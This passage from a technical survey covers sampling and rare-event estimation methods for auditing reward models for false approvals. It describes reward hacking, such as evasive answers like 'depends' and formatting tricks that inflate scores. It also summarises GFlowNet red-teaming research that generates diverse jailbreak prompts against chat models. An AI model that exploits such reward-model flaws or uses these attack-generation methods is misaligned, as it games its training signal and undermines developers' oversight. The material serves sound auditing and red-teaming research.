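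Best-of-n draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns garbage whenever any of the $n$ responses is garbage, which happens 1 percent of the time for $n = 100$ and 63 percent for $n = 10{,}000$. Best-of-n doesn't follow the tilted distribution. With $n = 100$ it almost never returns a plain correct answer, though such answers make up 43 percent of the tilted distribution at $\beta = 1$. Picking one of the $n$ responses at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, approaches the tilted distribution as $n$ grows.

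All these methods score a response only after generating all of it, which is practical for finding common flaws but not rare ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, looked for stories that a toxicity classifier rated more than 99 percent likely to be toxic. Their base model was trained to write simple children's stories, and rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one that qualified.

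### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo saves computation by scoring responses before they are complete. It keeps $K$ partial responses, called particles. At each step, the model adds a token to every particle, and the algorithm gives each particle a weight. It then draws $K$ particles from this set in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, so particles with high weights tend to replace those with low weights.

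A reward model can't be relied on for those weights, because developers train it to score complete responses. The weights come instead from a twist function, which estimates what a beginning is likely to lead to. The ideal twist for a beginning $y_{1:t}$ is

$$\psi^*_t(y_{1:t}) = \sum_{y_{t+1:T}} \pi_0(y_{t+1:T} \mid x, y_{1:t})\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $T$ is the length of the whole response. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes it as a look-ahead evaluator. It averages over everything the base model might write next and weights each ending by its final reward.

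In the four-answer example with $\beta = 1$, beginning A leads to a plain correct answer 90 percent of the time and a padded one 10 percent of the time, so its ideal twist is $0.9\,e^2 + 0.1\,e^3 = 8.7$. Beginning B leads to a plain correct answer 99 percent of the time and to garbage 1 percent of the time, so its ideal twist is $0.99\,e^2 + 0.01\,e^9 = 88.3$. The sampler therefore makes about ten copies of B for each copy of A, although B nearly always leads to a correct answer. The extra copies give the sampler a far better chance of reaching the garbage.

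In general the sampler may propose tokens from any distribution $q$, and the weight at step $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}$$

The first fraction corrects for proposing tokens more or less often than the base model would. The second measures how much the new token changed the twist's estimate of the final value. At the last step, the true value $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ replaces $\psi_T$, so bad twists waste particles, but the estimate of $Z$ stays correct on average and the samples still approach the tilted distribution as $K$ grows.

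Computing an ideal twist would require evaluating every possible continuation, so Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it. Their contrastive method raises the network's output on the beginnings of responses from the target distribution and lowers it on beginnings from the distribution that the current twists define. When exact target samples are too rare to collect, the method uses weighted samples from its own sampler.

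The trained twists can also be used to sample the tokens, with $q$ proportional to $\pi_0 \psi_t$, which steers generation toward high-scoring text from the start. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which uses such samples to repair the model, notes that this takes two forward passes per token, one for the base model and one for the twist.

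### Measuring what the sampler missed

If a sampler has never produced garbage, its samples give no sign that garbage exists. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the true value of $\ln Z$ is 8.81, but a sampler that missed the garbage would estimate it as 5.07. More samples that also missed the garbage would give estimates close to 5.07, so their consistency would not reveal the error.

Zhao and colleagues catch such errors by bounding $\ln Z$ from both sides. An ordinary run gives an estimate $\hat Z$ that equals $Z$ on average, so the average of $\ln \hat Z$ is at most $\ln Z$. For the upper bound, they place one exact sample from the target distribution among the particles and keep it through every round. The average of $\ln \hat Z$ over these runs is at least $\ln Z$.

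The gap between the two bounds is at least $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, q)$, where $q$ is now the distribution of the sampler's finished responses. A small gap therefore proves that the sampler is accurate in both directions. However, the upper bound requires an exact sample. If a flaw is so rare that rejection never finds an example, the bound is unavailable where it would be most useful.

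In the search for toxic stories, sampling complete stories from the base model and then weighting them mostly found nothing above the threshold. Resampling with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds together, and using the twists to choose tokens as well achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer particles.

Zhao and colleagues then compared single samples, without resampling, from several trained generators. The target weighted each text by the probability a classifier gave to "toxic" or "one-star review", which is equivalent to tilting with the logarithm of that probability as the reward and $\beta = 1$. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard algorithm for training policies against a reward, and DPG (distributional policy gradient) is a related algorithm designed to cover the whole target. The table gives divergences in nats.

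| Generator | Toxic stories, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$ | Toxic stories, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert\, q)$ | One-star reviews, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$ | One-star reviews, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert\, q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$ is large when the generator produces text that is rare in the target, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, q)$ is large when it misses text that the target contains. An auditor should care more about omissions, since a flaw missing from the samples won't be fixed. On toxic stories, PPO scored best on the first divergence and worst of the three methods on the second. This fits PPO's objective, which doesn't penalize a policy much for ignoring part of the target. It also suggests that a policy trained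 with PPO may exploit fewer flaws than the tilted distribution contains.

On a third task, filling in missing text, exact target samples were easy to get, and DPG rather than contrastive twists did best in both directions. All of these models were small (the largest was GPT-2 Medium) and the scorers were classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to reward models with billions of parameters.

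### Better and cheaper twists in 2026

A twist can predict reward accurately across prompts and still be useless for resampling. *LatticeSMC* (2026) trained a twist that predicted future reward across prompts with an $R^2$ of 0.90. But resampling only compares candidates for the same prompt, and among those the twist's correlation with the eventual reward was −0.04. The twist had mostly learned which prompts score well, which cancels out of the comparison just as a prompt's offset does. Averaging several twists or softening them only brought the results back to those of a sampler with no twist. A developer should therefore test a twist on candidates for the same prompt before trusting samples that depend on it.

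Several of the year's papers deal with diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and fill it in over several passes. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains why these models need twists too. If the reward enters only at the last pass, the samples follow the base model until then, with no guidance toward high scores.

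The usual way to score a partial text is to complete it several times and average the exponentiated rewards, which is slow when the reward model is large. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead train a twist, a function that scores partial texts directly and adds less than 5 percent to the computation of a forward pass. They make many training examples from one finished high-reward text by masking it to different degrees, which is not possible with a model that writes from left to right. Given the same running time, their sampler beat earlier ones on tasks that included toxic text and protein design.

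Sampling also works when the developer can see the base model's actions but not its weights or token probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs several copies of a closed model through a task, such as shopping on a website, and uses a small separate network to decide which copies to continue. Given enough compute, this outperformed GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares responses within a group. In principle, an auditor could use the same method to preview how a closed model would behave after training on a given reward.

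Its shortcut could hide rare hacks, though. The exact calculation averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over possible endings, but Hwang and colleagues train their network to predict the plain average reward, which is easier to learn and worked well in their tests. In the earlier example, beginning A has an average reward of 2.10 and beginning B, which sometimes leads to garbage, has 2.07, so the plain average slightly favors A. The exact calculation favors B by a factor of ten. This difference hardly matters to someone who wants a competent shopping agent, but an auditor is looking for rare, high-reward endings, which the plain average can hide.

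### GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, moves the work from sampling to training. It is a generator that learns to produce each text with probability proportional to a positive reward $R(y)$. Once trained, it needs no weights or resampling. A common loss, called trajectory balance, is

$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \big(\ln Z_\theta + \ln \pi_\theta(y) - \ln R(y)\big)^2$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator and $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of the total reward over all texts. The loss reaches zero for every text only when $\pi_\theta(y) = R(y)/Z$. Setting $R(y) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes the generator's target the tilted distribution. Because the loss applies to any text, wherever it came from, the generator can also learn from rare finds stored earlier in training.

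The evidence on GFlowNets comes from red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. The generator writes a prompt, a target model answers it, and a classifier scores how harmful the exchange is. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared GFlowNets with ordinary reinforcement learning. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, a plain policy-gradient method succeeded 98 percent of the time by writing almost the same prompt over and over, and those prompts never worked on nine of ten other models. The GFlowNet's prompts were varied, but only 12 percent succeeded.

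Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the temperature, $\beta$. If it is too low, the generated prompts lose variety, and if it is too high, most of them fail. To fix this, they collect the successful, natural-sounding prompts that the GFlowNet discovers during training and fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on them. This raised the success rate to 85 percent and kept the variety. Between 23 and 77 percent of the prompts also worked on each of the ten other models. The drawback for an audit is that fine-tuning weights every collected prompt equally, so how often the second model writes a kind of prompt no longer reflects that kind's share of the tilted distribution.

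The estimate $Z_\theta$ is another source of trouble, since errors in it can push the generator toward a narrow set of texts. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove it by comparing two samples at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}(y_1, y_2) = \left(\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)} - \ln \frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

The unknown total cancels without changing the best solution. Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs whose rewards differ by less than the scorer's random noise, and discard prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable. From 1,024 prompts, their method produced 134 distinct successful attacks, compared with about 18 for the earlier GFlowNet and 3 for PPO. All three methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, so success rate alone would not have shown this difference.

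In one control experiment, Kwon and colleagues used the classifier's raw score as the reward, and neither version of the GFlowNet found a working attack. The classifier gave gibberish a modest harmfulness score, often 0.2 to 0.3, and the generators settled on producing it. They treat this as an obstacle and filter the gibberish out. But someone auditing the classifier for reward hacks would be looking for that gibberish, and a fluency filter would hide it. The experiments also rely on a classifier to decide which attacks succeeded, so some of the reported successes may be false approvals.

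### Listing every one-token answer

None of these methods is needed for very short answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. The paper did this for ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking.

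With a complete list of scores for one-token answers, an auditor can find the approved set at any threshold and the level set at any score, with no sampling error. The list counts each token once, however plausible the token is. Combining the scores with the base model's probabilities would give the exact tilted distribution, so one-token answers would be a good test for samplers.

The ten models gave widely different scores. Their averages on this one prompt alone ranged from −30 to 17, so no single threshold would work for all of them. A 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma gave its top score to "LOVE" and also gave high scores to "wonder", "hope" and the obscure coinage "sonder". A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, based on Llama, scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, profanity and words for violence, while the Llama model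 gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Models with similar RewardBench rankings tended to give more similar scores, and sharing a base model made some further difference.

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where some 12,500 volunteers had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had the models score the more than 7,000 items as answers to a question similar to the one the volunteers answered. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. Ignoring ties, two models ordered about 78 percent of pairs the same way, and a model and the volunteers about 65 percent.

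The wording of the question mattered too. Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and used standard word lists to measure how positive or negative each token is. For the positive questions, most models drew finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal. If raters are always asked to pick the better response and never the worse one, the reward model may be less able to tell bad responses apart.

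A few answers scored well for both "best" and "worst", among them "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". An evasive answer that suits opposite questions is a plausible candidate for reward hacking because a policy could use it almost anywhere. Asking opposite questions and looking for answers approved for both is an easy way to find more. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For "worst", this held in eight of the ten models even after allowing for how positive the words were.

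Most troublingly, several terms for minorities were among the lowest-scoring tokens, in some models next to slurs and words for violent crimes. On the EloEverything list, the volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused the low scores, because such words appear disproportionately in examples that raters rejected. These are false rejections, so sampling only from the approved set would never reveal them. A policy trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

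Listing every possible answer becomes impractical at two tokens, since a vocabulary of 256,000 gives about 66 billion pairs. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that swaps tokens one at a time, using the network's derivatives to find swaps likely to raise or lower the score. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best single token had scored 4.56 on the "greatest thing" question, but "LIFE" with a bold marker before it and a period after it scored 9.45. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap means a 99 percent chance that a rater would prefer the longer answer, which differs from a one-word reply mainly in its formatting.

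Searches over longer strings produced ungrammatical mixtures of praise, emoji and remarks that the question is subjective. Strings of code fragments scored lowest for both "best" and "worst". A word for a religious group appeared in the lowest-scoring short strings for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. But each search returns only one extreme string, so it doesn't show how many similar strings the reward model would approve.

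## How much of the approved set does a batch of samples reveal?

A developer who samples a reward model's approved set wants to know how often the base model writes something that the reward model approves, what share of those approvals are false, and how many kinds of false approval there are. With $H_x$ for the false approvals inside the approved set $A_x$, the first two quantities are

$$a = p_0(A_x), \qquad h = \frac{p_0(H_x)}{p_0(A_x)}$$

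The product $ah$ is the chance that the base model's next response is a false approval. A few hundred samples are often enough to estimate $a$ and $h$, but samples can only give a minimum for the number of kinds.

In the earlier four-answer example, a threshold of 3 gives $a = 30$ percent and $h = 16.7$ percent, and the false approvals are either fabricated quotations or garbage. A program can estimate $a$ without a judge, but estimating $h$ requires a judge to read approved responses. A judge who reads 300 will find about 50 false ones, which puts the estimate of $h$ within about 4 points of the truth. But only one approved response in 3,000 is garbage, so there is a 90 percent chance that the judge sees none and reports only fabricated quotations.

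These estimates work only for samples that follow the base distribution within the approved set. Samples from the tilted distribution include too many high-scoring inputs, so each sample needs a weight of $e^{-r/\beta}$.

### Kinds nobody has seen

No sample can put an upper limit on the number of kinds of false approval. Suppose the reward model in the example had another hundred kinds, each making up a millionth of the approved set. A batch of 300 samples would miss all of them 97 percent of the time. The count also depends on how finely the examiner sorts, since excessive emoji and excessive exclamation marks could be one kind or two.

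A useful measure of what a batch of samples misses is the total probability of the kinds of false approval it doesn't contain, which statisticians call the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimator approximates this as the share of the sample made up of kinds that appear exactly once. If an examiner sorts 1,000 false approvals and 40 of them are the only one of their kind, the unseen kinds make up roughly 4 percent of false approvals. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the same estimator to study false statements. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between $0.608/n$ and $0.617/n$, so with 1,000 samples the root-mean-square error is at most about 2.5 percentage points.

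That 4 percent could contain one kind of false approval or ten thousand. The estimator can also miss a small flaw entirely. If all 50 false approvals in the example are fabricated quotations, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though garbage makes up 0.2 percent of false approvals overall.

### Counting every possible input

Both $a$ and $h$ depend on the base distribution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead gave every possible input equal weight in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*. They studied networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and estimated $\rho(z)$, the number of images that receive output $z$. The output is a logit, which is strongly positive for a confident prediction of one digit and strongly negative for a confident prediction of the other.

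Random images nearly always receive the most common outputs, so plain sampling can't measure the rare ones. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy, pushes a random walk toward outputs it has seldom visited. It divides the outputs into narrow ranges and keeps a running estimate $\tilde S$ of $\ln \rho$ for each, starting at zero. A step from image $x$ to image $x'$, with outputs $z$ and $z'$, is accepted with probability

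$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\tilde S(z) - \tilde S(z')}\, \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing each move. After every step, the algorithm adds a small amount to $\tilde S$ for the range where the walk now stands, so staying there gets harder. Once the walk has visited all the ranges about equally, the algorithm halves that amount, resets its count of visits and starts another round. At the end, $e^{\tilde S}$ is proportional to the number of images in each range.

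The original algorithm changes one random pixel at a time. The gradient-based version uses the network's derivatives to choose changes likely to reach less-visited outputs. On a small convolutional network, the original took 60 million steps, about ten days, to explore logits from −55 to −53. The gradient-based version covered −55 to 18 within two rounds.

Liu and colleagues checked their sampler on black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels. There are only 33.5 million of these, so they could run a network on every one, and the sampler's counts matched the true counts almost exactly. They then sampled 28-by-28 images using a digit classifier with 97.8 percent test accuracy. Real test digits received logits between −20 and 12, while most possible images were near −55, where the network assigns one of the digits a probability close to 1. They drew 200 images from each five-point range of logits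 and found no recognizable digit in those they inspected. Images with higher logits tended to have darker backgrounds, so the network may be relying on the background.

The sizes of the counts are less trustworthy than their ranking. Liu and colleagues estimate that images with a logit of 18 are $e^{5500}$ times rarer than those near −55, but only $256^{784}$ images exist, or about $e^{4347}$, so no ratio of counts can be that large. They also have no proof that the combined algorithm converges, and their run on a larger network, ResNet-18, had not converged.

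If every image is weighted equally, $h$ is close to 100 percent at any threshold. The dark backgrounds are more useful because they suggest a specific flaw that a developer can test on real digits.

### Adding human labels

OmniInput, a method from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, combines these counts with human judgments. People label a few samples from each output range, and their average label $r(z)$ estimates the share of good inputs in that range. For a scorer that approves everything at or above $\tau$, the precision and recall are

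$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{z \ge \tau} r(z)\,\rho(z)}{\sum_{z \ge \tau} \rho(z)}, \qquad \text{recall} \propto \sum_{z \ge \tau} r(z)\,\rho(z)$$

Precision is the share of approved inputs that are good, or $1 - h$. Recall is the share of all good inputs that the scorer approves. The formula for recall contains an unknown constant because the total number of good inputs is unknown. This constant cancels when we compare two thresholds, or two models on the same input space if their counts are on the same scale. Replacing $\rho(z)$ with the base model's probability of each score range would give precision and recall for plausible text.

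The weighting can hide the flaws that matter most in training. Suppose 1,000 inputs score 3 and 90 percent of them are good, while ten inputs score 4 and only one of them is good. Precision at a threshold of 3 is $901/1010$, or 89 percent, but training a policy to maximize the score would push it toward the ten inputs that score 4, nearly all of which are bad. A developer should therefore check $r(z)$ for each score range as well as the overall precision.

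Liu and colleagues first tested OmniInput on a small language model trained to write eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. There were only $10^8$ possible inputs, so they could compare the estimates with a full count, and the two were close. They then sampled text from two sizes of GPT-2 and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The score was the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. People rated how understandable the samples were, with 30 samples rated in each 0.1-wide range of scores. This came to about 600 samples per GPT-2 model for texts of 25 tokens and 300 per model in the other tests.

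At 25 tokens, both GPT-2 models had high precision and neither was clearly better. At 100 tokens, both had low precision, though the larger one did better. Llama 1 did better than Llama 2 on 25-token texts. The texts to which GPT-2 assigned the highest likelihood were outside the range chosen for labeling, because they mostly repeated a few words, such as "grocery stores". Anyone using likelihood to measure fluency would falsely approve these texts.

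The researchers also sampled a sentiment classifier, a version of DistilBERT with 91 percent accuracy on movie reviews. Many of the inputs it rated strongly positive were strings of unrelated words with a few terms of praise, such as "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". The classifier's ratings seem to depend on positive keywords and very little on grammar.

With 30 labels per range, the standard error of $r(z)$ can reach 9 percentage points, not counting disagreement between raters. When two people labeled the same samples in six ranges, the average label was between 0.19 and 0.26, and the reported variation was up to 0.05.

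### When every sample is clean

Suppose a judge reads $n$ independent samples from the approved set and accepts them all. If a share $h$ of the approved set were false, the chance of this result would be $(1-h)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $h$ that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

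In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons whose operations had not yet caused a particular complication.

If a batch of 10,000 sampled approvals contains no false ones, as many as 3 in 10,000 approvals may still be false. At that rate, ten million approved responses in a training run would include 3,000 false ones, even if the policy never learned to produce more of them.

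The bound applies to the average across the prompts in the sample. If the 10,000 samples cover 1,000 prompts, each prompt has only ten. Ten clean samples are consistent with up to 26 percent of a prompt's approvals being false, so the batch could easily miss a flaw that appears on a single unusual request. The bound also rises if the judge misses some false approvals. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the bound becomes $3/(0.8n)$, or 3.75 in 10,000.

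Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a few clean samples can be misleading. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests and used a trained classifier to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

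Some of that rise could come from the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one for 63 percent of requests. When a classifier is used to search for very rare flaws, a person should check the answers it flags.

### Correlated samples and missed regions

The $3/n$ bound assumes independent samples, but successive positions of a random walk resemble each other. A common correction divides $n$ by the autocorrelation time:

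$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} c_k}$$

where $c_k$ is the correlation between positions $k$ steps apart. If the denominator is 50, then 10,000 positions are worth about 200 independent samples, and the bound rises from 0.03 to 1.5 percent. Keeping only widely spaced positions saves the judge from reading near-duplicates. In the digit experiments, Liu and colleagues kept one image per 50,000 pixel changes.

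Sequential Monte Carlo has a similar problem because it copies partial responses. If 1,000 finished responses come from 20 early partial responses, they may reveal little more than 20 independent samples would about flaws that depend on how a response begins.

A missed region is worse than correlation. Suppose a random walk explores 90 percent of the approved set thoroughly and never enters the remaining 10 percent, where the reward hacks are. In general, if the walk misses a share $m$ of the approved set, the bound becomes

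$$h \le m + (1-m)\,\frac{3}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

With $m = 0.1$ this is at least 10 percent, no matter how many clean samples the judge reads. The autocorrelation time won't show the problem, since the walk may move freely within the region it has reached.

Starting many walks from very different inputs is a better test. If the walks settle into different ranges of scores or different kinds of response, they have not covered the whole set. A developer can also start one walk at a known false approval. If that walk never leaves the region around it and the other walks never reach that region, the sampler can't estimate how common the flaw is. The two-sided bounds from Zhao and colleagues are stronger evidence when an exact sample is available. For short answers, the developer can compare the samples with a complete list of approved answers.

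All these checks can miss a region that no walk enters and no developer has thought of. Independent draws from the base model don't have this problem, because they reach every region in proportion to its probability, but they are very slow to reach rare regions.

### Estimating very rare events

If the base model produces an approved response once in a million tries, a developer would need about three million samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a benchmark for estimating such probabilities with less computation. The task is to estimate how often a transformer of one, two or four layers, given random strings, has a chosen token as its top prediction. Wu and Hilton used $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and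 $10^{-5}$, but allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$ (65,536) calls to the model.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change:

$$P(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p_0(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

If garbage has probability 0.0001 under the base model and 0.5 under $q$, each garbage sample counts as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. Half the samples are garbage, so the average is 0.0001, which matches the probability under the base model. But if the search for a good $q$ never finds an input that triggers the event, the estimate is zero.

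The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to rare ones, so it doesn't need to find such an input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so any first part can be combined with any second part. From 65,536 activations it gets 4.3 billion combinations, and it estimates the probability as the share of them that would produce the chosen token. Wu and Hilton give an example where this kind of reasoning must do better than searching for an input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given output of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random.

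In their tests, importance sampling did better than QLD. However, before scoring each method, they adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. A developer estimating the probability of a truly rare event would not have those true probabilities.

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reversed the ranking with a re-evaluation, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They dropped the adjustment, used a measure of error that allows zeros, and fixed a bug in the QLD code. They also added GA-AMLS, a method that reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps. It starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40 percent closest to producing the token, copies those to bring the total back to 2,000, moves the copies with a random walk, and repeats. Multiplying the shares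 that survive each round gives the probability. At 40 percent per round, an event of probability $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds.

The table gives average errors, where lower is better. The errors in the first three columns weight overestimates and underestimates about equally, and those in the last three weight underestimates much more. ITGIS and MHIS are the two importance sampling methods.

| Method | Equal penalty, 1 layer | Equal, 2 layers | Equal, 4 layers | Underestimates cost more, 1 layer | Cost more, 2 layers | Cost more, 4 layers |
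|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling did badly because it often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, while GA-AMLS was less biased but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD better suits an auditor who is more worried about missing a hack than about a false alarm. It is also much faster, taking about 1.3 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model, compared with 408 seconds for GA-AMLS.

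The reference probabilities are also uncertain. An event of probability $10^{-9}$ should occur only about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48 percent. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain tokens, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD under the equal penalty.

Repeated runs of GA-AMLS on the same token mostly agreed to within about 25 percent, even when their shared answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The usual diagnostics didn't reveal the error either. The random walks accepted moves at close to the intended rate of 57 percent, and their autocorrelation times in the runs examined were 9 to 13 steps, far below the 900 steps per round. Such diagnostics can show that a walk is sampling its target distribution well, but not that the target is correct. The error more likely came from the assumed distribution of activations. With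 a normal distribution, the estimates for 11 of 12 tokens in the hardest test were at least a thousand times too low, compared with only one when the distribution had heavier tails.

A reward model usually computes its score by applying a linear layer to its final activations, so extrapolation could in principle estimate $a$, how often the base model's responses pass a very high threshold. But extrapolation produces no text for a judge to read, so it can't estimate $h$ or reveal what the approved responses have in common. It is also untested at the scale of a reward model, since the benchmark's largest model has four layers.

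### Rare responses from full-size models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole responses from models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their $q$ came from an unsafe version of each chat model, made by adding a steering vector to the model's activations. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples. To keep the correction weights from varying wildly, they blended the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's, and could switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

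An auditor could estimate $a$ by building a similar vector from high-scoring and low-scoring responses. Steering toward false approvals would require examples of them, which the auditor doesn't have for an unknown flaw.

Weighted Ensemble (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*) needs no second distribution. The base model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals while the algorithm groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to reach the threshold. The algorithm then copies some and drops others until each group has about the same number, and adjusts their weights to keep each group's total weight the same. Suppose 98 of 100 partial responses look ordinary and two look promising, each with a weight of 0.01. After the adjustment, there are 50 of each, and each promising one has a weight of $0.02/50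 = 0.0004$. If five of those end above the threshold and no others do, the estimate of $a$ is 0.002.

This estimate is correct on average however the algorithm forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. The developer can also reuse the same responses with a different threshold. Unlike activation extrapolation, the method produces text that a judge can read. If the judge rejects two of the five approved responses, the estimate of $h$ is 40 percent. But all five came from the same two beginnings, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent samples.

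## How do approved samples become a named flaw?

High-scoring responses usually share several traits. They may all be long, polite, neatly formatted and confident, while the reward model's score depends on just one of these. Before a developer can report a flaw, someone has to notice a shared trait, show that it raises the score, and show that people would object to it.

Wang and colleagues, who found that Skywork-V2-8B favors triple spaces, used language models for most of this work. Their program needs only the reward model's scores, so it also works on reward models whose weights are private.

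### Proposing a trait

The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, including medical advice, workplace emails and made-up events, and used language models to turn each topic into a set of user prompts. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. The answers are plain samples from a mixture of base models, with no threshold or tilting.

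Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed traits that distinguished the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues did not tell it that they were looking for flaws in a reward model, because it might have simply listed flaws it had read about. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers Skywork-V2-8B rated best appeared to be the worst, because a model that has to explain why an answer did badly tends to point out its faults.

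### Changing one trait at a time

A trait can be common among high-scoring answers without affecting the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which responses with negative sentiment also contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment would still give the positive responses a higher average score.

The remedy is a counterfactual pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt that differ in a single attribute. For an attribute $A$, Wang and colleagues measure

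$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y^{+A}) - r(x, y^{-A})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[j(x, y^{+A}, y^{-A})\big]$$

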